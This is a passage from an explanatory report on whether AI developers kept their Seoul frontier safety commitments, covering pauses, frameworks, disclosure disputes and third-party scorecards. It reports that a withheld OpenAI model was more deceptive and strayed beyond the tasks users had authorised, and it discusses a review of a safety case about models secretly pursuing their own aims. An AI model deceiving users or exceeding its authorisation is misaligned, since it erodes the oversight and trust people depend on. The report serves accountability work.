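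On balance, the rewrite appears to breach the duty to have the required procedure, at least for the most advanced models. There is no good public evidence that Anthropic has broken the promise to halt itself. OpenAI's exception is easier to defend because the company may use it only if the overall danger does not meaningfully grow. But it has the same basic flaw, because a competitor's carelessness can lower OpenAI's own standard.

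### When companies have held back

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had interrupted some of its research and training. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI said the cost and delays were great. Some training continued under tighter security, so a caption in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates the interruption by describing OpenAI as halting frontier training.

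That continued training may have conflicted with OpenAI's own framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and eleven days later some Astra training was running. OpenAI could plausibly answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the result and that its new security requirements were the safeguards its framework called for. But outsiders had no published standard for Critical safeguards to compare those requirements with.

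The clearest case of a withheld model came a month later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

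OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship product at a time of intense competition, which is good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch there. It is weaker evidence about commitment IV, because the framework's thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not deceptiveness. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate standard that the pledge did not require.

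One can still connect the decision to the pledge, because poor alignment raises the residual risk from a model's other abilities. The developer of a model skilled at cyberattacks relies partly on the model following instructions and partly on monitoring to keep the risk down. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions weakens both safeguards. But the public reports don't mention a threshold, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that lies and strays from its task.

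The halt also covered only the release of one model. OpenAI kept developing the series and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Because the company could improve on the model it had shelved, it never faced the extreme case in commitment IV, in which no available mitigation is good enough and the company has to give up the model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced Anthropic's latest delay, which postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies had to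 slow down.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

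Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise in February, but by the end of November it was holding back both training and releases. This supports its claim that it would still consider pausing even if no rule required it. However, Anthropic can now end such a pause whenever it likes without breaking its own policy. Amodei seems to want firmer rules for the industry. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called for legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

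A government has already stopped a model without waiting for its developer to agree. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. The department cited national security and used its export control powers, which don't depend on any threshold Anthropic had set.

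## Accountability and openness to outsiders: commitments VI, VII and VIII

Under the first five commitments, each company measures its models against limits it has set itself. The other three cover who inside the company is responsible for that work and how much of it outsiders can see.

### Commitment VI: responsibility inside the company

In commitment VI the companies promise to "adhere to" commitments I to V, so a company that describes good safeguards in its framework but never installs them has broken this commitment.

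The companies also promise to build internal governance, keep reviewing it, and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. An outsider can look for a named risk officer, a board committee that oversees safety, or an internal audit. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks it surveyed, so having some doesn't set a company apart. SaferAI's governance scores, discussed later, are meant to measure the quality of these provisions.

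Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example because it describes the company's arrangement in detail.

| Part | What the policy provides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees resources, receives reports of non-compliance | That the post exists, but not how often the officer refuses |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive each risk report and the decision based on it; the board approves policy changes after consulting the trust | The new policy and a list of changes |
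| Staff | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports; anyone on staff can report a breach anonymously | The procedure, but rarely the reports |
| Internal review | Regular checks on how Anthropic carries out the policy | Whatever Anthropic publishes |
| Outside review | About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Whatever Anthropic or the reviewer publishes |

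Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had become the risk officer by October 2024, according to AI Productivity. A co-founder has the standing to stop a launch but has an obvious interest in the company's success. The risk officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The board and the trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, so they can question it but don't have to approve it.

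The trust is more independent because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not yet done so when TNW published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

There is some evidence that the internal checks work. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed its tasks for measuring autonomy without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One set of tests also lacked the explicit safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

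Outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay, so the disclosure suggests that somebody was checking properly. The missing techniques were more serious than the delay, because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. But Anthropic judged for itself how serious its mistakes were, and it dealt with the late tests by extending the permitted interval from three months to six.

Outsiders cannot check whether a company's resources are "sufficient". The pledge gives no measure, and Anthropic's policy leaves the matter to its risk officer.

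### Commitment VII: what the public can see

Commitment VII requires "public transparency on the implementation" of commitments I to VI. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if the damage from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society.

The sentence is ambiguous about whether the test of proportion applies to both exceptions or only to commercial secrets. If it applies only to secrets, a company could withhold any information whose release would raise risk even slightly, however much the public would gain from knowing it.

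Each company applies the test itself. Suppose its testers find that a model gives good advice on four of the six steps in making a pathogen. Publishing which four would help an attacker, so the company can reasonably keep that secret, but it would struggle to justify hiding that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons.

The pledge doesn't require a company to mark what it has left out, so readers may not know that anything is missing. Anthropic's policy is better because it promises to disclose every redaction in the company's public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. Anthropic also promises to have an outsider judge whether the redactions are reasonable if the trust asks for a review. Otherwise, it has to do so only if the report both omits information important for judging the risk and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold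 for automating AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that threshold "a very high bar".

Companies that withhold details from the public "should still share" them with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body those governments appoint. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments doesn't define "trusted actors". It also adds "as appropriate", so it would be hard to prove that a company had told its government too little.

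### Which government gets the details

The eleven American signatories would share these details with the US government, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI with the Chinese government, and Naver and Samsung with the South Korean government. The British government co-hosted the summit and announced the pledge, but it is not the home government of any signatory because none has its headquarters in the United Kingdom.

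Google is the closest to an exception, because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. But the list names Google, so *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) treats the United States as its home government.

The home-government rule was probably necessary to get both American and Chinese companies to sign, since neither group would have promised to send confidential test results to the other's government. Under the rule, the US government may learn what OpenAI's models can do and the Chinese government may learn what Zhipu's can do, but neither has to tell the other or the two governments that hosted the summit. The details also have uses besides safety, since a report on how well a model breaks into computer systems would interest a government's own hackers.

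Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, but it has to rely on other arrangements because the pledge allows companies to treat it as a trusted actor without obliging them to. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let it test models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

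### Commitment VIII: explaining the part outsiders play

Under commitment VIII, a company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. The outsiders may be governments, civil society, academics or the public.

The words "if at all" mean that a company doesn't have to involve outsiders. It could comply in full by writing "no outsider tests our models or reviews our framework", but it would break the commitment if it hired excellent outside testers and never mentioned them. An honest admission that no outsiders are involved would still be useful, because customers and governments could take it into account. A company has little excuse for breaking this commitment, since one paragraph is enough to keep it.

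On a page about its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic names the British institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and METR among its outside testers. This is a fair answer about assessing risk, but Anthropic does not specify on the page who tested which model, or when.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke these commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google said beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

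| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a safety report, and opens it to all free users within days |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with specific test results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
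| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | UK parliamentarians publish their open letter, and Google replies through the press |

Google's first explanation was that the release was only a trial. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the full launch, according to TIME. By then the model was available to hundreds of millions of people.

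Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the first model card "meager". He suspected that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full launch. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate" and said that fuller reports would appear "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

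Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), contained results that were worth knowing on launch day. The model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, but it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It solved six of twelve challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google responded by testing for this ability more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

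PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the campaign's page now lists 63. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford. They asked Google to:

- accept that it has deployed a model once the public can use it;
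- set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models;
- say which governments and independent groups test each model, and when.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other outsiders included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the British institute access only after the March release.

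Like Google, other companies published safety reports late or not at all. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and had declined to write one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. PauseAI UK's director said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was close by.

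### Did Google break the pledge?

Commitment I required Google to assess the model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and there is no public evidence that it didn't. Its June report includes tests on a version labelled with the date of the March release, but doesn't give the test dates. Calling the release "experimental" doesn't exempt it, because making a model available to hundreds of millions of people is deployment in any ordinary sense. But companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google probably didn't breach the commitment by releasing the model before the British institute had seen it, though doing so defeated much of the purpose of having such an institute.

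Google's record on commitment VII is worse. It took 34 days to publish specific test results, and its public explanation didn't claim either of the pledge's two exceptions, which apply when publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. But commitment VII, like the reporting practice in the opening paragraphs, has no deadline, so the delay went against the commitment's purpose without clearly breaking it.

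The letter's strongest charge concerned commitment VIII. In April, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model. The 28 April document mentioned outside testers but didn't identify them.

The parliamentarians overlooked the June report, which has a section on outside testing. Independent groups had several weeks to test a version of the model from early May for risks such as scheming, cyberattacks and help with weapons, and they could turn its safety filters down or off. But the report describes these groups as civil society and commercial organisations, and the section doesn't mention any government. Google disclosed the British institute's involvement only in August.

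Google probably broke commitment VIII between March and August 2025. It could reasonably argue that the commitment asks for a general explanation of its process, not a list of testers for each model, and that it had described its testing programme in an earlier report. But governments are the first outsiders the commitment mentions, and Google left their role unexplained for five months, even after journalists had asked. It could have avoided this with one sentence in April, even one saying that no government had tested the model yet.

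### Third-party compliance reviews

An independent reviewer with access to Google's records could have settled much of this dispute by checking the dates of the tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for reviews of this kind, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises to run a certain test every six months and does so, it passes a compliance review even if the test is useless.

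They expect three benefits from outside review. Staff tend to follow rules more carefully when they expect an audit, and may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. The public, governments and rival companies get evidence that doesn't come from the company itself, which matters more now that some companies adjust their safeguards to what competitors do. The company's board learns whether managers are following the policy.

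The main objection to these reviews is that a reviewer may see information that would help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take staff time and money, which small companies find harder to spare, and a careless review could give false reassurance. Homewood and colleagues recommend borrowing precautions from other industries, such as vetting reviewers and logging which files they open. These precautions seem adequate for checking when tests were run or who approved a launch, since that doesn't require access to model weights.

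A review's usefulness depends on its scope. In the paper's minimal version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, the accountants work with technical experts who examine internal records and systems, and the company publishes a summary. Only the thorough version would give outsiders much evidence of whether the company had kept its promises.

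Anthropic and G42 had both promised compliance reviews by May 2025. OpenAI made a narrower promise to have outsiders audit its security. A White House commitment from 2026, discussed later, also provides for outside audits. Anthropic's current policy limits its yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

As of early December 2026, no compliance review of Anthropic appears to be public, and it is unclear whether G42 has published one. Anthropic promises in its policy to commission a review but not to publish it, so the lack of a public report doesn't prove the company skipped the review. Commitment VIII still requires Anthropic to explain whether outsiders have checked that it follows its policy.

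Outsiders have published reviews of other kinds. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but those reviews are closer to checks of the company's reasoning than of its compliance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little help from the company.

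Google DeepMind had assumed that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do such harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. This is a good objection, although the outage was an accident and so is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers couldn't tell from the public documents whether Google had used its argument in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. A compliance reviewer would need access to the company's internal records to find out.

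## How the signatories' records have been scored

Even without access to a company's internal records, an outsider can judge a good part of its performance by working through five questions:

1. Has the company published a safety framework?
2. Did it publish by the deadline?
3. Does the framework deal with severe risks?
4. Does it contain everything the eight commitments ask for?
5. Does the company follow it?

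The questions get harder as the list goes on. Anyone can answer the first two in a few minutes, but the next two take an afternoon of comparing the framework with the pledge. The last usually depends on evidence only the company has, such as the dates of its tests. A company with no framework fails at the start because there is nothing to read or follow.

### All twenty signatories

The twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later. The same twelve companies were on METR's list in March 2025, about a month after the deadline. They therefore published on time or only a few weeks late, and none of the other signatories had published a framework by December.

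In the table, a date in brackets shows when the latest evidence for that row comes from.

| Signatory | First framework | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | By March 2025 | Original version (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, without the old unconditional promise to pause |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Original version, with little on catastrophic risks (December 2025) |
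| G42 | By March 2025 | Original version (December 2025) |
| Google | May 2024 | Version 3.0 (July 2026) |
| Magic (joined later) | By March 2025 | Original version (December 2025) |
| Meta | By March 2025 | A newer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (July 2026) |
| Microsoft | By March 2025 | Original version (December 2025) |
| Naver | June 2024 | Original version (December 2025) |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025 | Original version (December 2025) |
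| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025 | Final version of August 2025; the company now belongs to SpaceX |
| IBM | None | A summary of its existing AI governance practices (December 2025) |
| Samsung Electronics | None for frontier models | A document on AI that runs on devices (December 2025) |
| Inflection AI | None | None (early 2026) |
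| Mistral AI | None | None (July 2026) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None (early 2026) |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | None (July 2026) |
| MiniMax (joined later) | None | None (June 2026) |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None | None (June 2026) |

By December 2025, METR had recorded revisions to only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Keeping an old framework is not a breach in itself, but a company that wrote its plan in early 2025 was planning for much weaker models than today's.

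IBM and Samsung fail on the question about severe risks. IBM described how it already governs AI but gave no plan for managing severe risks from frontier models. Samsung did write a safety framework, but it covers models small enough to run on a phone or television, which are unlikely to help someone build a weapon.

The three Chinese companies do some of this work because the law requires it. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of public chatbots in China must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. A national standard from April 2025 adds 31 categories of risk to check. These rules mostly concern content, discrimination and reliability, so they cover part of commitment I and very little of the commitments on thresholds and halting.

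Any of the missing companies could start without much difficulty. METR offers sample frameworks, including one for companies not yet at the frontier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published another in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

### The Midas Project's report card

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, published its grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fulfilled every component of the pledge as worded. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

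The Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not covered every component. By METR's count, only six of the sixteen lacked a framework for severe risks, so at least four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete. The other six signatories covered every component, but none earned more than a B-. The Midas Project found that thresholds were vague and left gaps at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

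The Midas Project's approach is the fairest of the three to the companies, because it measures them against what they signed. Its main weakness is that the grades are out of date. The project graded some documents when they were only days old, and xAI's when it was still a draft. The four later signatories are missing, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all changed their frameworks since. Each letter grade also combines whether a clause exists with whether it is any good.

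### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, set a much higher standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

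- identifying risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet;
- analysing risks and setting limits on them;
- reducing risks through safeguards and security;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks.

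The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each, xAI and Nvidia at 16% each, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%.

That median leaves out the companies that published nothing. If each of the eight signatories without a suitable framework scored zero, the median for all twenty would be about 10%. A zero is slightly harsh on IBM and Samsung, whose documents might have earned a few points.

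Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best clause any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It might copy Anthropic's detailed description of a risk officer, for example, and Meta's account of how a catastrophe could unfold. Copying would help most with governance, where the best clauses together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. It would help least with analysing risks and setting limits, where the best clauses would score only 39% because every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept.

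The 54% figure is evidence against the excuse that nobody knows how to write a better framework, because other companies have already written each of the better clauses. It doesn't show that a single company could carry out all those clauses at once, or what that would cost.

Two of the scores need particular care. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third. This need not mean favouritism, since advice from people who think in terms of these criteria would naturally produce a framework that scores well on them. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

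### The Future of Life Institute's index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers, seven of them signatories, on much more than their safety frameworks. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas.

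Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+ and Z.ai a D-, while xAI and Mistral failed. The two companies that have not signed the pledge, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, received a D- and an F.

Only one of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul pledge, and for it the institute recorded how far each company had put its framework into practice. In an earlier edition of the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) let companies choose between having no framework, one they were still implementing, and one that was substantially implemented. In 2026 Anthropic and Meta were in the last group, with most of their policies and safeguards in operation, while OpenAI and Google were still implementing theirs. These entries rest largely on the companies' own word, so OpenAI may have described its progress more modestly than Meta did. The index also lists xAI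 as still implementing its framework, although xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey.

The risk assessment grades come closest to measuring whether companies do what they promise, because they cover tests that companies have run, not tests they plan to run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Z.ai and Mistral received an F because they had disclosed so little. According to the institute, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Most thresholds for biological weapons are based on something close to what these trials measure.

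The index also found that OpenAI had been using its model widely inside the company for some time before outside testers finished their work. Whether that conflicts with the pledge depends on the meaning of "deploy", which is unsettled. Either way, the testers' results came too late to protect against the risks of internal use.

### Why the results differ

Five signatories appear in all the recent comparisons. The table also shows how many of METR's nine elements each company's framework contained in December 2025.

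| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI score | Institute's grade for frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | F |

The two columns differ mostly because the groups measured different things. METR recorded whether a framework covers a subject at all, and across the twelve companies it found 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. SaferAI rated many of the same passages on how detailed and firm they were. This is how Google DeepMind can have all nine of METR's elements and score 20% from SaferAI.

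SaferAI's criteria also include things the pledge never mentions, such as internal audits and a dedicated risk officer, so a company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still score badly. SaferAI also takes points off for phrases like "as appropriate", which the pledge itself uses several times, so a company could lose points for repeating the pledge's own wording in its framework.

SaferAI and the institute rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher because Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen and more detailed monitoring after release, while Google's has more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". That difference is too small to mean much. The institute's reviewers preferred Google's framework and also rated Google higher overall, with stronger grades for its risk assessments and information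 sharing.

The institute's overall grade can be a poor guide to whether a company kept the pledge. Z.ai finished above xAI, even though xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not. The reviewers failed xAI on current harms, partly over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. Such abuse is serious, but it has little to do with whether xAI published a framework and set thresholds. On frameworks alone, the reviewers graded xAI slightly higher than Z.ai.

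All three scorings put Anthropic first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. However, the institute's reviewers chose their own grades and assessed Anthropic's newer policy. They criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause but still judged its framework the best of the nine.

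### Objections to the scores

The most serious problem is that a company's documents can be much better or worse than its practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do careful work but write little about it, and overrate companies that write well but do less. The study of the White House commitments had the same problem.

xAI is a good example. It undertook in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. In the final version, quoted by METR, xAI says that independent tests put its models below a human professional at cyberattacks and that it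 therefore relies on ordinary refusals. That may be a fair assessment of the danger, and the earlier thresholds were only a draft. But a reader who scored the final document alone would never know that a model had already passed the company's first attempt at a limit.

Scoring documents also gives companies an incentive to improve their writing, since that can raise a score without any more testing. California's SB 53 makes this riskier, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company the size of Google, but it still gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask whether the company intends to do what it adds to its framework.

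SaferAI's scores also do not measure whether a threshold is set at the right level. A company could define its threshold for biological weapons precisely and score well, even if it set that threshold so high that no model would cross it until the danger was obvious.

Comparing AI with aviation may be unfair, because aviation learned to manage risk from decades of accidents. Stelling and colleagues agree that their standard is aspirational. They chose it because governments and investors may come to rely on these frameworks as they do on safety rules in other dangerous industries. AI's shorter history is a good reason not to treat a score of 18% as a failure, but it is a weaker defence for a company that lacks a clause its competitors have already written.

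The institute's index has different limits. It relies on official reports being true. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the index does not assess it, which leaves much of the security side of commitment III ungraded. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of an A and an F. SaferAI's scores are easier to dispute because it publishes its reasoning.

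Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies with open models. It argued that businesses that download its models can adapt them and build in the controls they need, whereas with closed models a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that fits this approach. It is small, free to download, and checks text and images against safety rules a business writes in plain language.

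Mistral's objection is fair for some of the grades, because a safety benchmark run on the bare model doesn't measure the effect of filters that a bank or hospital adds later. But someone who downloads the model to plan an attack won't install those filters, so deciding beforehand what would be too dangerous to release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The pledge makes no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while giving away its Llama models.

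Mistral may have written a safety framework that it hasn't published. It has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of models with systemic risks must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Supplying one privately would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul, but if it has done so, it could settle much of the criticism by publishing the document.

### Naver's framework, commitment by commitment

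Naver's record is middling. It published its framework in June 2024, a month after signing and more than seven months before the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the document among the companies' safety frameworks, and METR found that it covers both loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. Naver therefore passes on publication, timing and subject, but the details of its framework fall short.

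| Commitment | What the framework contains | Kept on paper? |
|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks | Tests every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Largely |
| II: set thresholds | Types of severe risk, but no capability thresholds | Probably not |
| III: explain mitigations | Safeguards for deployed models, but no plan for securing weights | Partly |
| IV: plan for a breach | A condition for not deploying, but none for halting development | Partly |
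| V: keep investing | A process for updating the framework | Probably |
| VI: accountability | Some provisions for oversight | In outline |
| VII: inform the public | The published framework itself | Unclear |
| VIII: explain outsiders' part | General provisions for oversight | Unclear |

Naver's testing schedule, which calls for tests every quarter or when a model's performance increases sixfold, is among the more precise. The sixfold rule needs an open-ended measure, such as computing power, because a model that already answers 20% of a test correctly can't do six times better. But without a promise to draw out a model's full abilities, every quarterly test could be wrongly reassuring.

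The missing thresholds are the biggest failing. Suppose Naver tests a new model and finds that it can guide a chemistry student through two of the five steps in making a nerve agent. The framework requires the test and prohibits release unless the safeguards work, but it doesn't specify whether two steps out of five is too many. Naver's managers would have to decide that after seeing the result, with a launch date approaching, which is what setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

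Naver could argue that its deployment rule is a threshold based on safeguards, which the pledge allows. That would be more convincing if the framework specified how well the safeguards had to perform. SaferAI gave Naver 7% for analysing risks and setting limits, and only Cohere scored lower. Naver could also argue that its HyperCLOVA X models are not frontier models, so commitment II would barely apply. This is the stronger defence, though Naver weakened it by publishing a framework to manage the risks of such models.

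Naver has no plan for securing model weights, which is a clear gap under commitment III. On commitment IV, it can refuse to release a model but has no written rule for when to stop building it.

The later commitments are easier to satisfy but harder to judge. METR had recorded no revision of Naver's framework by December 2025, eighteen months after publication, but commitment V doesn't require one. SaferAI scored Naver's governance at 18%, the company's best result and close to the median. METR counts internal and external oversight together as accountability, so its mark for Naver doesn't show whether the company has explained what role outsiders play.

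It remains unclear whether Naver follows its framework, but its precise schedule could help answer that. Nine full quarters passed between July 2024 and the end of September 2026, so the company should be able to point to about nine rounds of tests. It could publish their dates without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

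## Why the companies agreed to sign

No law required the companies to sign, and most of what they promised would take money or time. Knowing why they signed helps in judging how long they will keep their promises. A company that signed for the publicity, for example, got most of what it wanted on the first day and may have less reason to follow through.

### What the evidence is worth

In the UK government's press release, thirteen of the original sixteen signatories explained why they had signed. No company would have admitted there that it signed to please the government, but the statements do show what each one chose to stress. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's focus on misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted it to prioritize the most likely problems. Cohere's framework later had the same priorities and contained very little about catastrophes.

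Other statements are weak evidence of why the companies signed. Inflection said it looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, but it has never published one. xAI's statement came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser, so it may reflect his hopes more than Elon Musk's.

The officials' statements should also be read with caution, because they were announcing a success. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a world first for so many companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and Michelle Donelan praised the "better representation across the globe". They evidently wanted a long and varied list of signatories. That may help explain why the text is so flexible, since companies in California, Beijing and Abu Dhabi all had to accept it, but this is an inference from the result.

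Accounts from the people who negotiated the text would be better evidence than press quotations. Singer gives a second-hand account, but only of the approach to Chinese companies.

A company's later conduct is harder to fake than a statement, but it doesn't fully show why the company signed in May 2024. A company may have signed in good faith and changed its mind when competition increased, as Anthropic says it did.

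### Some companies were already doing it

The pledge mostly described documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a step towards "broader implementation" of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Anthropic's Michael Sellitto pointed to the company's existing policies and testing. Signing required little of the two companies and gave their own approach the backing of two governments.

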